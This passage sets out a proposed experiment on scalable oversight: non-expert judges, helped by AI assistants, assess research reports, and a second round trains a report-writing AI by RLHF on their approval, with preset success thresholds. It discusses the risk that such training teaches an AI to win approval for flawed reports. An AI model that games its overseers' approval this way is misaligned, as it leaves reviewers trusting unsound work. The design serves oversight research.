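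The method can be applied to research reports. A study could give the same reports to students, engineers and machine-learning researchers from neighbouring specialties, each with three assistants of increasing strength. It should measure the gap between judge and assistant by how well each does *alone on these reports*, since a model with a high general rating may still be bad at spotting missing controls. Collecting 1,414 judgements from people for each of the nine combinations would be too expensive. Weaker models could act as judges in all nine, with people tested only at a narrow, a medium and a wide gap.

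The experiment should plot how much more accurate assisted judges are than the model alone, because judges who deferred to the model would become more accurate as it improved.

### A second round with an AI that has learned from the verdicts

Even if assisted judges succeed on fixed reports, the experiment needs a second round, because training an AI on their approval can change which flaws remain. In that round, the laboratory would train a report-writing AI with RLHF, using the assisted judges' verdicts as the human feedback. New judges would then assess reports from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

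A cheaper version of the experiment would skip training and have the AI write 16 reports on each question, keeping the one with the highest predicted approval. This is a weaker test of the judges than training is, but if they failed it, that would be a good reason not to proceed to training.

The flaws have to come from the AI this time, so planted errors can't provide the answer key. To build one, the laboratory would have to rerun the experiments, run controls that the AI hadn't reported, and test the conclusions on data the AI had never seen. It should compare three numbers before and after training: the share of reports that are sound, the share that judges approve, and the share of *flawed* reports that judges approve. A comparison group trained on the answer key itself would show how much improvement was possible.

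### Results to decide on in advance

Researchers should publish their thresholds before collecting data, since almost any mixed result could otherwise pass for success. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable for a model that is right 75% of the time:

| Measure | Supports transfer | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted non-experts compared with the model alone | A gain of about five points or more, clearly above zero | No gain, with a margin of error that rules out four points |
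| Response to the model's verdicts | Judges correct at least half of the wrong ones and keep at least 90% of the right ones | Judges correct under a quarter of the wrong ones, or spoil as many as they correct |
| Reasons for rejecting flawed reports | Judges usually name a real fatal flaw | Judges often reject the right report for the wrong reason |
| Kinds of flaw | Judges also gain on missing controls and faulty interpretation | Judges gain only on flaws that a search or calculation can confirm |
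| Wider capability gap | The gain over the model persists | The gain disappears as the assistant gets stronger |
| After training on the verdicts | More reports are sound, and approval of flawed reports rises by less than five points | Approval rises while the share of sound reports stays flat or falls |

The experiment needs a separate threshold for how much the critic helps. If judges did as well with open consultancy as with a critic, the benefits of assistance could still carry over to research, but the result would give no reason to add a critic.

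The experiment would leave the question open if experts did no better than unaided non-experts, or did worse than the model. A large gain on planted flaws would also be inconclusive until judges showed a similar gain on natural ones.
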